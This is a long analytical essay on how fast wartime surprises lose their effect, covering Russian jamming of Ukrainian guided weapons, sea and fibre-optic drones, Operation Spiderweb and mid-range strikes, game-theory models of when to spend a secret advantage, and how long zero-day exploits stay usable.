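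Jamming may not fully explain Excalibur's decline. Ukraine had similar trouble with guided shells from other countries, including some that do not use GPS, and nobody has explained why. Kyiv Post says Ukrainian crews may have entered inaccurate target coordinates or heights, but such errors would explain so steep a fall only if they had become much worse during 2023. Ukrainian gunners gave up on Excalibur, which also took longer to prepare than an ordinary shell, and the United States stopped supplying it.

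The Joint Direct Attack Munition, or JDAM, is a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one. It surprised the Russians when Ukraine introduced it in February 2023, but within weeks they had learned to jam it, and some bombs missed by more than a kilometre. The manufacturer delivered a version more resistant to jamming in May. The Russians then stepped up their jamming. According to Ukrainian assessments, the hit rate reached its lowest point in July but was above 60% for much of the year.

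According to RUSI's *Jamming JDAM*, a commentary from the British defence institute, a JDAM bomb's motion sensors can still bring it within 30 m of the target when GPS is jammed, compared with 5 m or less with GPS. That loss of accuracy is serious against a single vehicle but matters less against a large depot. The much wider misses in Ukraine suggest a cause besides simple jamming, such as spoofing or poor starting data from Ukraine's Soviet-built aircraft. Jamming also creates problems for the Russians, because a strong transmitter reveals its position to Ukrainian artillery and can disrupt Russian radios and satellite navigation.

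In 2022, Ukraine used HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher, to destroy ammunition depots and command posts far behind the front. Jamming could later push the rockets 15 m or more off target, enough to miss a pontoon bridge. One Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that jamming had made HIMARS "completely ineffective" by the second year, but this was an exaggeration, since Kyiv still considered the rockets effective. The Ukrainians began sending drones to destroy known jammers before firing the rockets, which worked in some cases, and asked for older, unguided cluster rockets that jamming cannot affect.

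The GBU-39 small-diameter bomb did much better, with nearly 90% of those dropped from aircraft hitting their targets. But Ukraine first received the bomb only in November 2023, and the assessments end in April 2024, so this figure covers five months of use at most. A ground-launched rocket version did badly in its first tests, partly because of jamming. Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that still worked in 2024 to become less effective in the same way within a year.

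### Sea drones

Ukraine had almost no navy, so it built uncrewed boats, filled them with explosives and steered them into Russian warships by remote control. By 2024 it had damaged or destroyed a third of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, mostly with these sea drones and missiles. The Russians moved many ships away from Ukraine and kept them in port. Kirichenko, an analyst writing for Australia's Lowy Institute in 2025, said the success rate of sea drone attacks fell from 85% to under 10%.

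Kirichenko gives no source for these two figures and does not say which months they cover or what counted as a success. If the first figure comes from a handful of early attacks, a few lucky hits could have inflated it. The second may reflect a harder task, because Ukraine had to attack ships in defended harbours once the easy targets had left the open sea.

Even if the figures are right, they understate what Ukraine gained. A fleet that stays in port to avoid sea drones cannot blockade the enemy's coast. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, concludes that the drones helped Ukraine push back a much stronger navy and secure its export routes, though they did not give it command of the sea. Ukraine keeps this benefit as long as the Russians believe the drones would sink their ships if the ships left port.

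Ukraine also found other uses for its sea drones. In January 2025, some carried small flying drones close to the shore and launched them against Russian air defences. In May, sea drones armed with American air-to-air missiles shot down two Su-30 fighters. The original method still worked where the Russians were less prepared. On 23 November 2026, seven sea drones got past the defences of Benghazi in Libya and sank a Russian corvette there, according to Інше ТВ's *Україна нарощує далекобійні удари по РФ. Куди б'є, чому не задоволені партнери* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by The New York Times. The Russian navy had known about sea drones for four years but had presumably not expected them in Libya.

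### Drones that cannot be jammed

Most of the small drones at the front are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot wearing video goggles flies into a soldier or vehicle. At first, pilots controlled almost all of them by radio. In 2023 most worked on two frequency bands, around 868 and 915 MHz, so a jammer that covered both could bring down a large share of them. A soldier could also easily intercept a drone's video by tuning a portable receiver to the right frequency, and work out from it where the drone was heading.

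Both sides then began moving their drones to new radio frequencies to avoid jamming, and adapting their jammers to cover the enemy's new frequencies. For *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy interviewed 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers. She found that by 2025 the drones were using frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 MHz, and many had changed to digital video and switched rapidly between frequencies. Every new band forces the enemy to build and deploy more jammers, and neither side has enough to protect the whole front.

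A fibre-optic drone has no radio signal to jam. It unrolls a glass fibre about as thin as a human hair, which carries the pilot's commands and the video, and gives a clearer picture than radio does. Russia was the first to use these drones on a large scale and still led in late 2025, according to CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, by the retired Australian general Mick Ryan. However, the drone has to carry a heavy spool, and the fibre can snag or break.

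Fibre-optic drones forced troops to rely on physical defences again, such as improvised armour, small arms and interceptor drones that ram the attacker. These defences work against every kind of drone, but each protects only a small area. Kostiuk and colleagues go too far in saying that the fibre-optic drone made the contest between drones and jammers obsolete, because both armies still fly many radio-controlled drones and still jam them. Ukraine also started using fibre-optic drones itself. No comparable figures exist for the drones' early and later hit rates, so it is unclear how much of their advantage has gone.

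### Fog and jet engines

The Russians had another brief success in the autumn of 2025, when they attacked with armoured vehicles in thick fog. Most Ukrainian drones had ordinary daylight cameras and could not find the vehicles. In early November the Russians used the fog to break into Pokrovsk, a city they had been trying to take for more than a year. Ukraine then fitted many of its drones with thermal cameras, which detect heat. In an article for CEPA, an American think tank, David Axe credits these cameras with ending the Russian advantage. Russian gains along the whole front peaked at about 70 km² a day at the start of December and fell to about 10 km² a day by the end of the year.

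The cameras cannot fully explain the change in daily gains, which also depended on the weather, losses and how many fresh troops each side had. Most Russian attacks were still on foot, and the gains kept growing for several weeks after the attack on Pokrovsk. The timing is consistent with Axe's explanation, but confirming it would require figures for vehicle attacks in fog before and after the new cameras arrived.

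Russia had long attacked Ukrainian cities with Shaheds, slow propeller-driven drones that Ukraine had become fairly good at shooting down. In the summer of 2026, it began to send large numbers of a jet-powered version, which flies faster and higher, leaving defenders less time to react. According to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine seeks response to new Russian air offensive*, Russia used about 1,500 of them in July and 3,200 in September.

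Ukrainian officials said they were intercepting about 60% of the jet drones in early September. By mid-October the rate had reached 77%, according to Antena 3's *Ucraina doboară până la 80% din dronele rusești cu reacție*, mainly because of faster interceptor drones. It slipped to about 74% when an American military satellite service that many interceptors rely on was disrupted for ten days. At September's rate of use, about 3,200 drones a month, raising interception from 60% to 77% would cut the number getting through from about 1,280 a month to about 740. But if Russia launched about 5,600 a month, as many would get through as before, even with the higher interception rate.

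### How long is the adaptation cycle?

Commentators often say that each side adapts within weeks. The table compares the cases that have figures for both an earlier and a later date.

| Weapon or method | Earlier result | Later result | Time between | Main countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excalibur shells | 55% hit | 6% hit | 7 months | GPS jamming |
| Sea drones | 85% succeeded | Under 10% succeeded | Unknown | Keeping ships in port |
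| Russian attacks in fog | 70 km² gained a day | 10 km² gained a day | 4 weeks | Thermal cameras |
| Jet-powered drones | 40% got through | 23% got through | About 6 weeks | Faster interceptor drones |

The intervals are shorter than the full adaptation times because the first figure rarely dates from the weapon's first use. For example, Ukraine had been firing Excaliburs since 2022, and Russia had introduced its jet drones by 2025.

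Expert estimates are shorter. Samuel Bendett, a specialist on Russian drones, surveyed both sides' technology in summer 2025 and concluded that they developed new drones and defences in cycles of two weeks to three months. CEPA also quotes Kirichenko, who thought the cycle usually took a few months but sometimes only a few weeks. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told The New York Times in 2024 that a new weapon was at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appeared, and that a radio lasted about three months before it needed reprogramming or replacing. Ukrainians told Ryan in October 2025 that a new technique for getting drones through Russian air defences could be out of date a week or two after it first worked.

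The experts based these judgments on interviews, visits and close observation of the war, but none of them took a sample of new weapons and timed how long each one stayed effective. They probably remember the quickest cases best, and many of their examples involve radio, where changing software or frequency can be enough to adapt. Building shelters and new factories takes much longer.

The estimates also measure different things. Bendett timed the development of new equipment, while Patt timed how long it took for the first countermeasure to appear. A weapon can remain useful long after its first countermeasure, so a two-week cycle does not mean that a new weapon is worthless after two weeks. The Russians learned to jam JDAMs within weeks, but the bombs kept hitting most of their targets for much of the year.

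### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked four air bases deep inside Russia with 117 FPV drones. It had smuggled the drones into the country and hidden them in modular houses on trucks. President Volodymyr Zelensky confirmed that the drivers did not know what they were carrying. The roofs opened by remote control near the bases, and the drones flew at bombers parked in the open. The SBU had spent more than 18 months preparing the operation, which it called Spiderweb.

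The SBU says the drones hit 41 aircraft and did more than $7 billion of damage, a claim it repeated a year later in Censor.NET's *Anniversary of the "Spider's Web" special operation* (2026). Zelensky said the raid had put more than 30% of Russia's bombers of this type out of action. Outside estimates were lower. American officials told Reuters a few days after the attack that it had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10, and satellite pictures showed about a dozen wrecked or badly damaged. The Russian defence ministry put the damage at 2 billion roubles, about $27 million, according to Actualno's *Русия никога не е била унижавана така* (2026). That is less than the price of one modern fighter, so it is hardly believable for an attack that destroyed several bombers.

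Russia began building large shelters at the Engels bomber base in April 2025, after Ukrainian long-range drones attacked it in January and March. Spiderweb came later, so it did not prompt this work, though it may have sped it up. A satellite picture from June 2026 shows at least 17 shelters under construction, according to УНИАН's *На фоне ударов Украины РФ начала строить огромные укрытия*, which summarises an article in the American defence publication The War Zone. Before building the shelters, Russian crews had tried laying car tyres on the bombers and painting false aircraft on the concrete. The new shelters may not stop a cruise missile, but they should protect against small drones and hide which spaces are occupied.

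Russia has also moved its bombers between bases, which takes far less time than building shelters. In November 2026 UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Strikes Put Russia’s Strategic Bomber Fleet on the Run* attributed the moves to Spiderweb and later attacks. UNITED24 is a Ukrainian government project, so it has an interest in exaggerating their effect. But the same month, RFE/RL's *The Coverup* presented satellite images of other Russian air bases that also show Russia changing how it houses its aircraft.

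Ukraine does not appear to have repeated Operation Spiderweb on a similar scale, but it has continued to destroy parked aircraft by other means. The SBU claims that its long-range drones hit 15 aircraft on Russian airfields during 2025 (Newdick, 2026, *Ukrainian Drone Strikes On Parked Russian Aircraft Seen In “Greatest Hits” Video*). Less than two weeks after Spiderweb, Israel used drones it had smuggled into Iran to attack air defences and missile launchers there. The method could thus still surprise a different country, even one that had just seen it used against Russia.

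The raid destroyed aircraft that Russia no longer makes or makes very slowly, so these losses will last longer than the surprise. Russia still bombed Ukrainian cities more heavily in 2026, as it built more drones.

### The mid-range strikes of 2026

In October 2025 Ryan judged that Russia had taken a slight lead in battlefield drones and tactical adaptation, partly because of Rubikon, an elite drone organisation that attacked Ukrainian supply routes and drone crews. Ukraine had started hunting Rubikon's operators by August 2025. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026), this had greatly weakened Rubikon by early 2026, and rapid expansion was probably also lowering its standards. By May 2026 the institute, an American research group that openly favours more aid to Ukraine, thought Ukraine was ahead.

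Ukraine's main advantage was in mid-range strikes, which hit targets roughly 20 to 300 km behind the front. Before 2025 it concentrated on the front line and on targets far inside Russia, leaving the roads and depots in between relatively safe. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine is winning the drone war with strike campaign behind Russian lines* counted at least 365 mid-range strikes in the year from March 2025, using videos released by Ukrainian units. Almost half hit air defences, missile systems or radars. Those strikes opened the way for more drones, including ones flying much deeper into Russia.

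In the spring of 2026 Ukraine expanded the campaign, helped by an American drone, the Hornet, which costs about $5,000 and has a range of about 150 km. Its pilot controls it through SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, which is much harder to jam than an ordinary radio link. Russian officials said they first saw Hornets in March. By May Ukrainian drones were hitting trucks more than 160 km behind the front, on the highways that link Russia with occupied Crimea. The Russian-appointed governor of Kherson region restricted civilian trucks on one of these highways.

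Russia's advance slowed at the same time, to an average of 2.9 km² a day in the first four months of 2026 from 9.8 km² a year earlier. The mid-range strikes were only one possible cause. SpaceX cut off the Russian army's access to Starlink on 1 February, and the institute also credits better Ukrainian planning.

The Institute for the Study of War expected Russia to find countermeasures eventually. A Russian military blogger it quoted in May doubted that Russia would do so within six to 12 months. By July, Russia had several partial countermeasures. It hid petrol in water tankers and diesel in milk trucks, and sent fuel in small convoys guarded by pickups with machine guns, according to *Russia tries to jam Musk's Starlink systems to counter Ukrainian drones*, a Reuters report in the Hindustan Times. Russia also deployed jammers that could each disrupt Starlink over about 20 km². Ukraine had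 found about ten of them and attacked at least two, one within hours of detecting it.

Rob Lee, an American military analyst, said in July that Russia was beginning to have some success in countering the campaign, which would become harder to sustain if Russia made more jammers. Two months later, the campaign was still hurting the Russians. Farrell (2026), in *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways*, found drone crews attacking Russian supply lines daily despite the countermeasures. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, reported that mid-range drones were still effective in some of the heaviest fighting. Ukraine's advantage had therefore lasted at least six months after the Hornet appeared. But neither report gives hit rates, so the advantage may already have been shrinking.

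Ukraine also increased its longer-range attacks. By 20 November 2026 it had carried out nearly 500 strikes that year on targets more than 500 km away, more than in the first four years of the war combined (Fakti.bg, *Ukraine has expanded its long-range strikes deep inside Russia*). Russia knew this threat well and claimed to shoot down more than 1,000 drones on some days, yet its refineries were producing about 30% less than a year earlier. Kyrylo Budanov, who heads Zelensky's office, conceded that such strikes could not win the war alone, and the American official Elbridge Colby argued that they were not helping to end it.

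The strikes also tie up Russian forces when the drones fail to reach their targets. Інше ТВ reports that Russia has had to move air defences away from the front and use warships to escort its merchant ships. If Russia sent those air defences back because most drones no longer got through, more drones would get through again.

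## When is the best moment to spend a surprise?

A side that expects its new weapon or trick to lose its effect soon after the first use wastes the advantage on something minor if it strikes too early. But if it waits too long, the enemy may fix the weakness by chance, or the war may end. Hankey's 1914 advice against trying out new devices in minor actions addressed the waste but not the danger of waiting.

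### Axelrod's dice

In 1979, Axelrod compared choosing when to use a surprise to gambling on a die. Each roll represents the current stakes, and the player can take the payoff or pay to roll again. His figures fit a game in which every roll costs $3.50 and stopping pays $3 for each spot on the die. A player who accepts any roll averages $7, while one who holds out for a three or more averages $8.25, the most any strategy can average. Holding out for a six takes six rolls on average, which cost $21 for an $18 payoff.

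In the military version, the roll stands for the stakes, or how much a successful surprise would be worth on a given occasion. The stakes depend on the resource as well as the occasion, since a trick that works against tanks is worth little in an air battle. Axelrod proved that the holder's best policy in such problems is to set a threshold for the stakes, use the resource whenever they reach it, and otherwise wait.

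If opponents save their best deceptions for important occasions, a source of information that has been right for years on small matters may fail on an important one. Axelrod concluded that leaders tend to overestimate how well they can predict their opponents when the stakes are high. He also thought that better technology for observing an enemy might increase the potential for surprise, presumably because leaders trust what they can watch.

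Waiting makes less sense in a long peace. If a resource has a constant yearly risk of failure, it can lose much of its value before the next important event. Axelrod, who credited the point to a colleague, noted that its holder may do better to use it in peacetime, for example to mislead a rival about which weapons to buy.

### The value of a resource

In *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), Axelrod and Iliev adapted the model to secret ways of breaking into computers. They described each such resource by two probabilities. Its stealth, S, is the probability that it will still be usable next year if its holder uses it now. Its persistence, P, is the same probability if its holder doesn't use it now. They also included a discount rate, w, because a gain next year is worth less than the same gain today (90% as much if w = 0.9).

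Suppose the holder adopts a threshold T. In any year, the stakes s reach the threshold with probability Pr(s ≥ T). The holder then uses the resource and gains G(T), the average of all stakes at or above the threshold. It may also still have the resource next year. If V is what the resource is worth today, this chance is worth wSV. In a year when the stakes are too low, the holder gains nothing and has a chance worth wPV of keeping the resource. The total value is therefore

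V = Pr(s ≥ T) · [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] · wPV

V appears on both sides because a resource that survives the year puts its holder in the same position as before. Collecting the terms that contain V gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) · G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) · w(P − S)]

The numerator is the gain the holder expects this year, and the denominator is the share of its value that the resource loses in a year. It loses a share of 1 − wP whether or not the holder uses it, through discounting and the chance that the enemy finds the weakness unprompted. It loses a further w(P − S) in years when the holder uses it.

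This example uses a fair die with w = 0.9, P = 0.8 and S = 0.4, so using the resource halves its chance of lasting another year. A holder who uses it only on a roll of three or more does so in two-thirds of years and gains 4.5 on average each time, for an expected gain of 3 per year. The yearly drain is 0.28 plus two-thirds of 0.36, or 0.52. Dividing 3 by 0.52 gives a value of 5.77. The table repeats the calculation for each threshold, and then for a die whose faces pay 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

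| Use the resource on | Chance of use per year | Value if faces pay 1 to 6 | Value if payoffs double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any roll | 100% | 5.47 | 16.4 |
| Second face or higher | 83% | 5.75 | 17.8 |
| Third face or higher | 67% | **5.77** | 19.2 |
| Fourth face or higher | 50% | 5.43 | **20.3** |
| Fifth face or higher | 33% | 4.58 | 20.0 |
| Sixth face only | 17% | 2.94 | 15.7 |

With ordinary payoffs, the holder should act on a three or more. With doubling payoffs, it should wait for the fourth face or higher, because the rare large prizes justify a longer wait.

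A holder who acts on a three or more uses the resource about 1.4 times on average before losing it, and has a 9% chance of losing it unused. Waiting for a six raises that chance to 50%. In this example, waiting too long is a far worse mistake than acting too soon. A holder who accepts any roll gives up 5% of the possible value, while one who waits for a six gives up half. If payoffs double with each face of the die, the two mistakes are about equally bad, as accepting any roll loses 19% and waiting for a six loses 23%. Setting the threshold one face too high or too low gives up at most 6% in either case, so a rough idea of the probabilities may be enough.

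### When to wait

The same model gives a simpler rule for a single decision. Using the resource today lowers its chance of survival from P to S, so the holder gives up w(P − S)V in future value and should act only if today's stakes are at least that large. In the example with ordinary payoffs, this loss is 0.36 times 5.77, or about 2.1, so a roll of two is just too small. With doubling payoffs, the loss is about 7.3, so the holder should pass up a payoff of 4 and take a payoff of 8.

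Low stealth favours waiting because the holder is likely to lose the resource by using it. At a persistence of 0.8, the best threshold in Axelrod and Iliev's calculations is a three if stealth is 0.4 or less, a two if it is 0.5 or 0.6, and any roll if stealth is higher. Japan's Type 93 torpedo had high stealth, since survivors of its attacks usually blamed submarines, so Japan had little reason to save it for a decisive battle.

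High persistence favours waiting because the resource will probably still be there when a better occasion comes. If stealth is always half of persistence, raising persistence from 0.1 to 1 changes the best policy from acting on any roll to waiting for at least a four. An attacker whose preparations may be discovered any day, such as Ukraine once its drones were in trucks near Russian air bases, should act almost at once.

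Waiting also makes sense when the stakes are occasionally very large, as the doubling payoffs show. If the stakes never change, waiting has no benefit. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of criminals who sell stolen credit card details and earn about the same in any month. These criminals should use a software flaw immediately and keep using it as long as it works.

A country that suffers only minor attacks in quiet years may conclude that its enemies can do no worse, when they are saving their best methods for a war.

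### Did China act too soon?

Axelrod and Iliev compared their model with four real cases. They thought the timing made sense in three, including Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. The exception was a trade embargo rather than a cyber attack. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with a Japanese patrol ship near disputed islands. China then stopped exporting rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for electronics and cars. It supplied 97% of the world's exports, and Japan bought half of them. Japan released the captain within three days.

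Axelrod and Iliev considered this a mistake. China's hold on the market could have lasted for years if nobody had noticed the danger, so persistence was high. Stealth was low, because the connection with the captain was obvious and importers could respond by opening mines elsewhere. A resource with high persistence and low stealth has a very high threshold for use, and the dispute over a fishing captain hardly met it. They believed China could not coerce anyone the same way again, because Japan, the United States and others had begun investing in their own production.

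Later events count against this part of their argument. In April 2025 China restricted rare-earth exports again, during a trade dispute with the United States. China still refined around 90% of the world's supply, and some carmakers had to halt production. Importers had understood the method for fifteen years but had not built enough mines and refineries to counter it. China's resource thus had much more stealth than it seemed to have in 2014, and China had lost less by using it early.

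The other cases are weaker evidence for the model than they look. After Stuxnet became known, Iran attacked the Saudi oil company Aramco and damaged 30,000 of its workstations. The code contained mistakes that suggested haste, and the company noticed the attack promptly. Axelrod and Iliev attribute the early use to high stakes, since Iran wanted to show that it would not be passive. They attribute China's routine computer espionage, which continued when little was at stake, to low persistence or to high stealth against careless targets. Similar explanations could fit almost any date an attacker might have chosen. In 2014, a writer on a University of Kent blog objected that the case studies never assign values to the variables or use the formula, but found the concepts very useful.

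### Stakes, losses and rising tension

Among other objections to the model, Paulson and Griffin argued in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* that stakes are too poorly defined to measure, since people in a polarised political setting treat every situation as high-stakes. If a government's advisers rate every crisis a five or a six, the government can no longer use the threshold to decide when to wait.

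Their complaint about losses is also reasonable. Relations between Germany and the United States suffered after Germany learned of allegations that the United States had tapped Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. A formula that counts only gains will encourage governments to use such methods early and often. Axelrod and Iliev did say that an estimate of the gain should include political damage, but their die example leaves it out. If every use takes 2 points from the holder through retaliation or lost goodwill, the best threshold in the example with ordinary payoffs rises from a three to a four, and the value of the resource falls from 5.77 to 3.26.

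Paulson and Griffin built an alternative model in which the holder collects gains for as long as the weapon stays hidden and suffers losses after the victim finds it. They showed that if gains and losses stay constant or shrink at a steady rate, the holder should either use the weapon at once or never use it. Their formula mistakenly counts later gains in full even though the weapon might become useless before its first use, but correcting this doesn't change the rule. Delay then shrinks the whole total, so waiting makes a good attack less valuable and never makes a bad one worthwhile.

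They also simulated gains that rise or fall at random from one period to the next. Larger swings favoured earlier use in one of their examples but often favoured later use in their version of Stuxnet. These results are hard to apply because they picked the best date knowing the whole sequence of gains, which an attacker can't know in advance.

A more basic problem is that Axelrod and Iliev assume each year's stakes are independent of the last, like rolls of a die. In a real crisis, moderate stakes are often followed by high ones. Suppose a two usually comes during a lasting peace and a four usually comes just before a war. A country could then be right to use the resource on a two and hold it back on a four. Axelrod knew in 1979 that a threshold is not always the best policy when stakes depend on earlier ones, and he and Iliev acknowledged that their assumption fits short periods badly.

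### A game with one informed side

In all these models the target finds the weakness with a fixed probability, but a real opponent learns from what the attacker does. The game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this problem in the 1960s for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. According to *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (Sandomirskiy, 2015), their reports were meant to provide a framework for repeated disarmament talks with the Soviet Union, in which each move could reveal what a side knew.

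*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) gives a small example of a model in which two players with opposite interests play the same game over and over, but only one of them knows which game it is. A coin toss selects one of two games. In every round, the informed player chooses the top or bottom row of a table while the other chooses the left or right column. The informed player scores 1 for top-left in game 1 or bottom-right in game 2, and nothing otherwise. Both players see each other's moves after every round, but the uninformed player does not see the score.

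A spy story with the same structure makes the numbers easier to follow. An intelligence service has secretly recruited a clerk in one of two ministries. Every night its courier visits one ministry, and the other side's security service chooses one to watch. The courier gets a document only if he visits the clerk's ministry while the watchers are at the other. By morning the watchers know where he went, but not whether he got anything.

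If the courier goes to the clerk on the first night, the watchers can only guess where he will be, so he gets a document with probability 1/2. After that they know where the clerk works and watch that ministry every night, and the courier gets nothing more. If he ignores what he knows and tosses a coin each night, he visits the right ministry half the time, and half of those visits go unwatched. Because his movements reveal nothing, he gets an average of 1/4 of a document a night for as long as he likes.

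Over ten nights, going straight to the clerk brings 0.5 documents and tossing a coin brings 2.5. Tossing a coin for nine nights and going to the clerk on the tenth brings 2.75. The last night is the best time to use the secret because the watchers have no later night to act on what they learn.

Keeping the secret entirely until the last night is exactly optimal only in games of up to three nights. In a four-night game it earns 5/4, but the courier can earn 9/7 by visiting the clerk's ministry on the first night with probability 4/7 instead of 1/2. The watchers learn a little from where he goes, but too little to reduce what he can earn in the remaining three nights. In longer games the early leaks should be smaller still, because a leak on the first night can hurt him on every later night.

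### How much a secret can add

Aumann and Maschler proved a general limit on such gains. Over n rounds, the informed player can earn more than n times the best rate it could sustain forever, but the extra grows no faster than √n. To earn the extra, the player has to act on its knowledge, which shifts the opponent's belief. That belief is a probability, so it cannot keep moving toward the truth once it is close to certainty. Renault shows that the expected changes in belief, added up over n rounds, grow at most in proportion to √n.

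The courier's secret can add at most √n documents over n nights. Over 100 nights, he can gain 25 documents by tossing a coin, and the secret can add at most 10 more, or 40%. Over 10,000 nights, he can gain 2,500 by tossing a coin, and the secret can add at most 100, or 4%. In a long game the true extra is much smaller than this bound, because giving away information lowers the average rate he can sustain indefinitely. A secret of this kind can decide a short contest, but its average contribution per round approaches zero as the contest gets longer.

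The informed side should not always hide what it knows in a long contest. It should use its knowledge in every round if the opponent could do nothing with the information. Renault also describes a game in which the opponent has one response that is perfect if it knows nothing and others that are perfect if it knows the truth. Complete secrecy and complete openness both earn the informed player nothing in the long run. But it can pick one of two moves at the start, with a 3/4 chance of picking the one that suits the real situation, and repeat that move in every round. The opponent becomes 75% sure of the truth and never learns any more. None of its responses works well at that level, so the informed player earns 1 a round indefinitely.

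In theory at least, this shows that the advantage from a secret need not fade once its holder starts using it. The advantage lasts because the holder reveals a fixed part of the secret and then stops. A commander with a new missile has less freedom to do this, since the first launch may show the enemy most of what it needs to know.

Sandomirskiy studied how much depends on whether a player can reveal information in small amounts. He looked at games that would be fair if the informed player forgot its secret, so that all its winnings come from the secret. In some of these games, its total winnings grow in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. In others, they never exceed a fixed sum, however long play lasts. For example, suppose a trader knows the true value of a share. If prices can move by any amount, the trader can profit from many tiny changes, each revealing very little.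 If prices can move only in whole cents, every profitable trade reveals a sizeable amount, so the trader's advantage is gone after a limited number of trades.

The informed side can also pay to make its moves harder to read. Anderson and Smith (2013) call this obfuscation in *Dynamic Deception*, and mention diversions that distract an enemy. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, this spending increases the resource's stealth, so it should lower the stakes at which the resource is worth using.

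So far the secret has stayed the same. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) treats a version in which the hidden situation changes at random over time. What the uninformed player has learned slowly goes out of date, and its belief drifts back towards the long-run average. The informed player may reveal information at some beliefs and keep quiet at others, letting the belief drift. In the spy story, the clerk might change ministries from time to time. The watchers would have to find him again after each move, so the service could benefit from the same trick repeatedly.

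All of this assumes that the informed side knows what its opponent believes, which an attacker seldom does in practice. Sorin and Zamir (1985), in *A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides*, showed that Aumann and Maschler's results no longer hold if the informed player is unsure about the opponent's beliefs. In general, such a game does not have a value, meaning a single amount that one side can secure and the other can hold it to. A courier who doesn't know whether the watchers already suspect the clerk has no safe rule for how much to reveal.

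### Building trust and cashing it in

The courier's quiet nights only preserve the secret, but a deceiver can sometimes use the waiting time to make the eventual surprise larger. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses a person who must decide whether to trust an adviser who may be a friend or an enemy. The person can judge the adviser only by how reliable the advice has been. An enemy therefore has a reason to give accurate and valuable advice until the victim relies on it, and then exploit that trust by lying about something important.

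Suppose the victim thinks an adviser is equally likely to be a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who lies half the time. One true message raises the probability that the adviser is a friend from 50% to 67%, and a second raises it to 80%. The victim learns from true messages only because some enemies would have lied by then. If the victim knew that every enemy told the truth for the first ten messages, the victim would learn nothing about the adviser from those messages.

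This makes the timing harder for the deceiver than in Axelrod's dice game. Each round of honest advice builds trust but also helps the victim, so a deceiver who waits for the perfect occasion may give away more than the final lie gains. The deceiver may also run out of time. Galiani and Mettola La Giglia (2026), in *Le Bureau des Légendes*, modelled double agents whose employers keep learning about them from their work, and concluded that the arrangement always collapses eventually.

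The draft paper *Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Bils, Judd and Smith, 2024) combines secret knowledge with a target that reacts. It opens with the tennis player Andre Agassi, who had found a way to read an opponent's serve. He said that hiding this ability was harder than returning the serve. For most of the match he resisted using what he knew, saving it for the points that could decide the match.

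In this model, a target faces one of two situations in each period and wants to choose the action that suits it. A spy may or may not be able to see what the target does. If the target suspects that it is being watched, it sometimes chooses the wrong action to mislead the spy, even though this leaves it worse off. A spy who cannot see the target always makes the same cautious move, so the first time the spy does anything else, the target knows it is being watched.

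Suppose a spy loses 0.25 a period by guessing blindly and nothing by guessing perfectly, and the target loses 0.2 by misleading the spy. A spy who strikes while the target is completely open avoids the 0.25 loss once. After that, the target knows about the spying and acts truthfully only 60% of the time, so the spy loses 0.24 a period, barely better than having no intelligence.

The spy does best to wait, striking with some probability in each period so that the target can't work out when the strike will come. Each quiet period makes the target less suspicious and more open, which makes striking more tempting. Once the target puts the chance that someone is watching at 20% or less, it stops misleading the spy, and a watching spy strikes for certain. If the target starts at 50%, it reaches that point within three quiet periods. Silence is then good evidence that nobody is watching only if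 it lasts longer than that.

In the model, the spy cannot hide the reason for its success, because a single informed move always reveals it. Bils and colleagues recognise that this doesn't fit cases such as the breaking of the German Enigma cipher, where a victim could attribute an enemy's good move to something else. They intend to relax the assumption. With such cover, a spy could presumably strike more than once before the target worked out what was happening.

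## How long does a zero-day exploit last?

To apply these models, you have to know how likely a secret is to survive, and researchers have tried to measure this for software flaws. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about or hasn't yet fixed, and a zero-day exploit is code that uses such a flaw to break into computers. An exploit can be used many times, though people often describe it as a single-use weapon. The US National Security Agency (NSA) used one for more than five years, and after it leaked, other attackers used it on hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners hadn't installed an available fix.

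### From discovery to the last unpatched machine

A flaw begins as a programmer's mistake and can go unnoticed for decades. Whoever finds it in secret still has to write an exploit for it. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) found that a private research group took a median of 22 days to write one. The owner can then use the exploit, sell it or keep it in reserve.

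Using an exploit does not necessarily reveal the flaw. The victim has to notice the intrusion, find traces of it and work out how the intruder got in. Someone then has to tell the software's maker, which writes and publishes a correction, called a patch, and every user has to install it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed, and many of them first learn of the flaw this way. As a result, the number of people who can use the flaw often jumps just as patched machines stop being vulnerable to it.

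An exploit is therefore "single-use" only in the sense that the maker can learn about the flaw just once. Until then, the owner can use the exploit on many victims. Afterwards, anyone can use it on machines without the patch, and some machines never get one. Ablon and Bogart call a flaw "immortal" if the maker no longer updates the product. Programmers may also unknowingly remove a flaw when they rewrite part of a program, but leave it in older versions that people still use.

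An intruder's access can outlast the flaw too, because a patch does not remove someone who is already inside. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's security firm. In 2025 intruders went undiscovered for a median of 14 days, but in espionage cases the median was 122 days. Some intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a hidden program for controlling network equipment, stayed for nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete activity records after 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intruder they can no longer tell which flaw it used.

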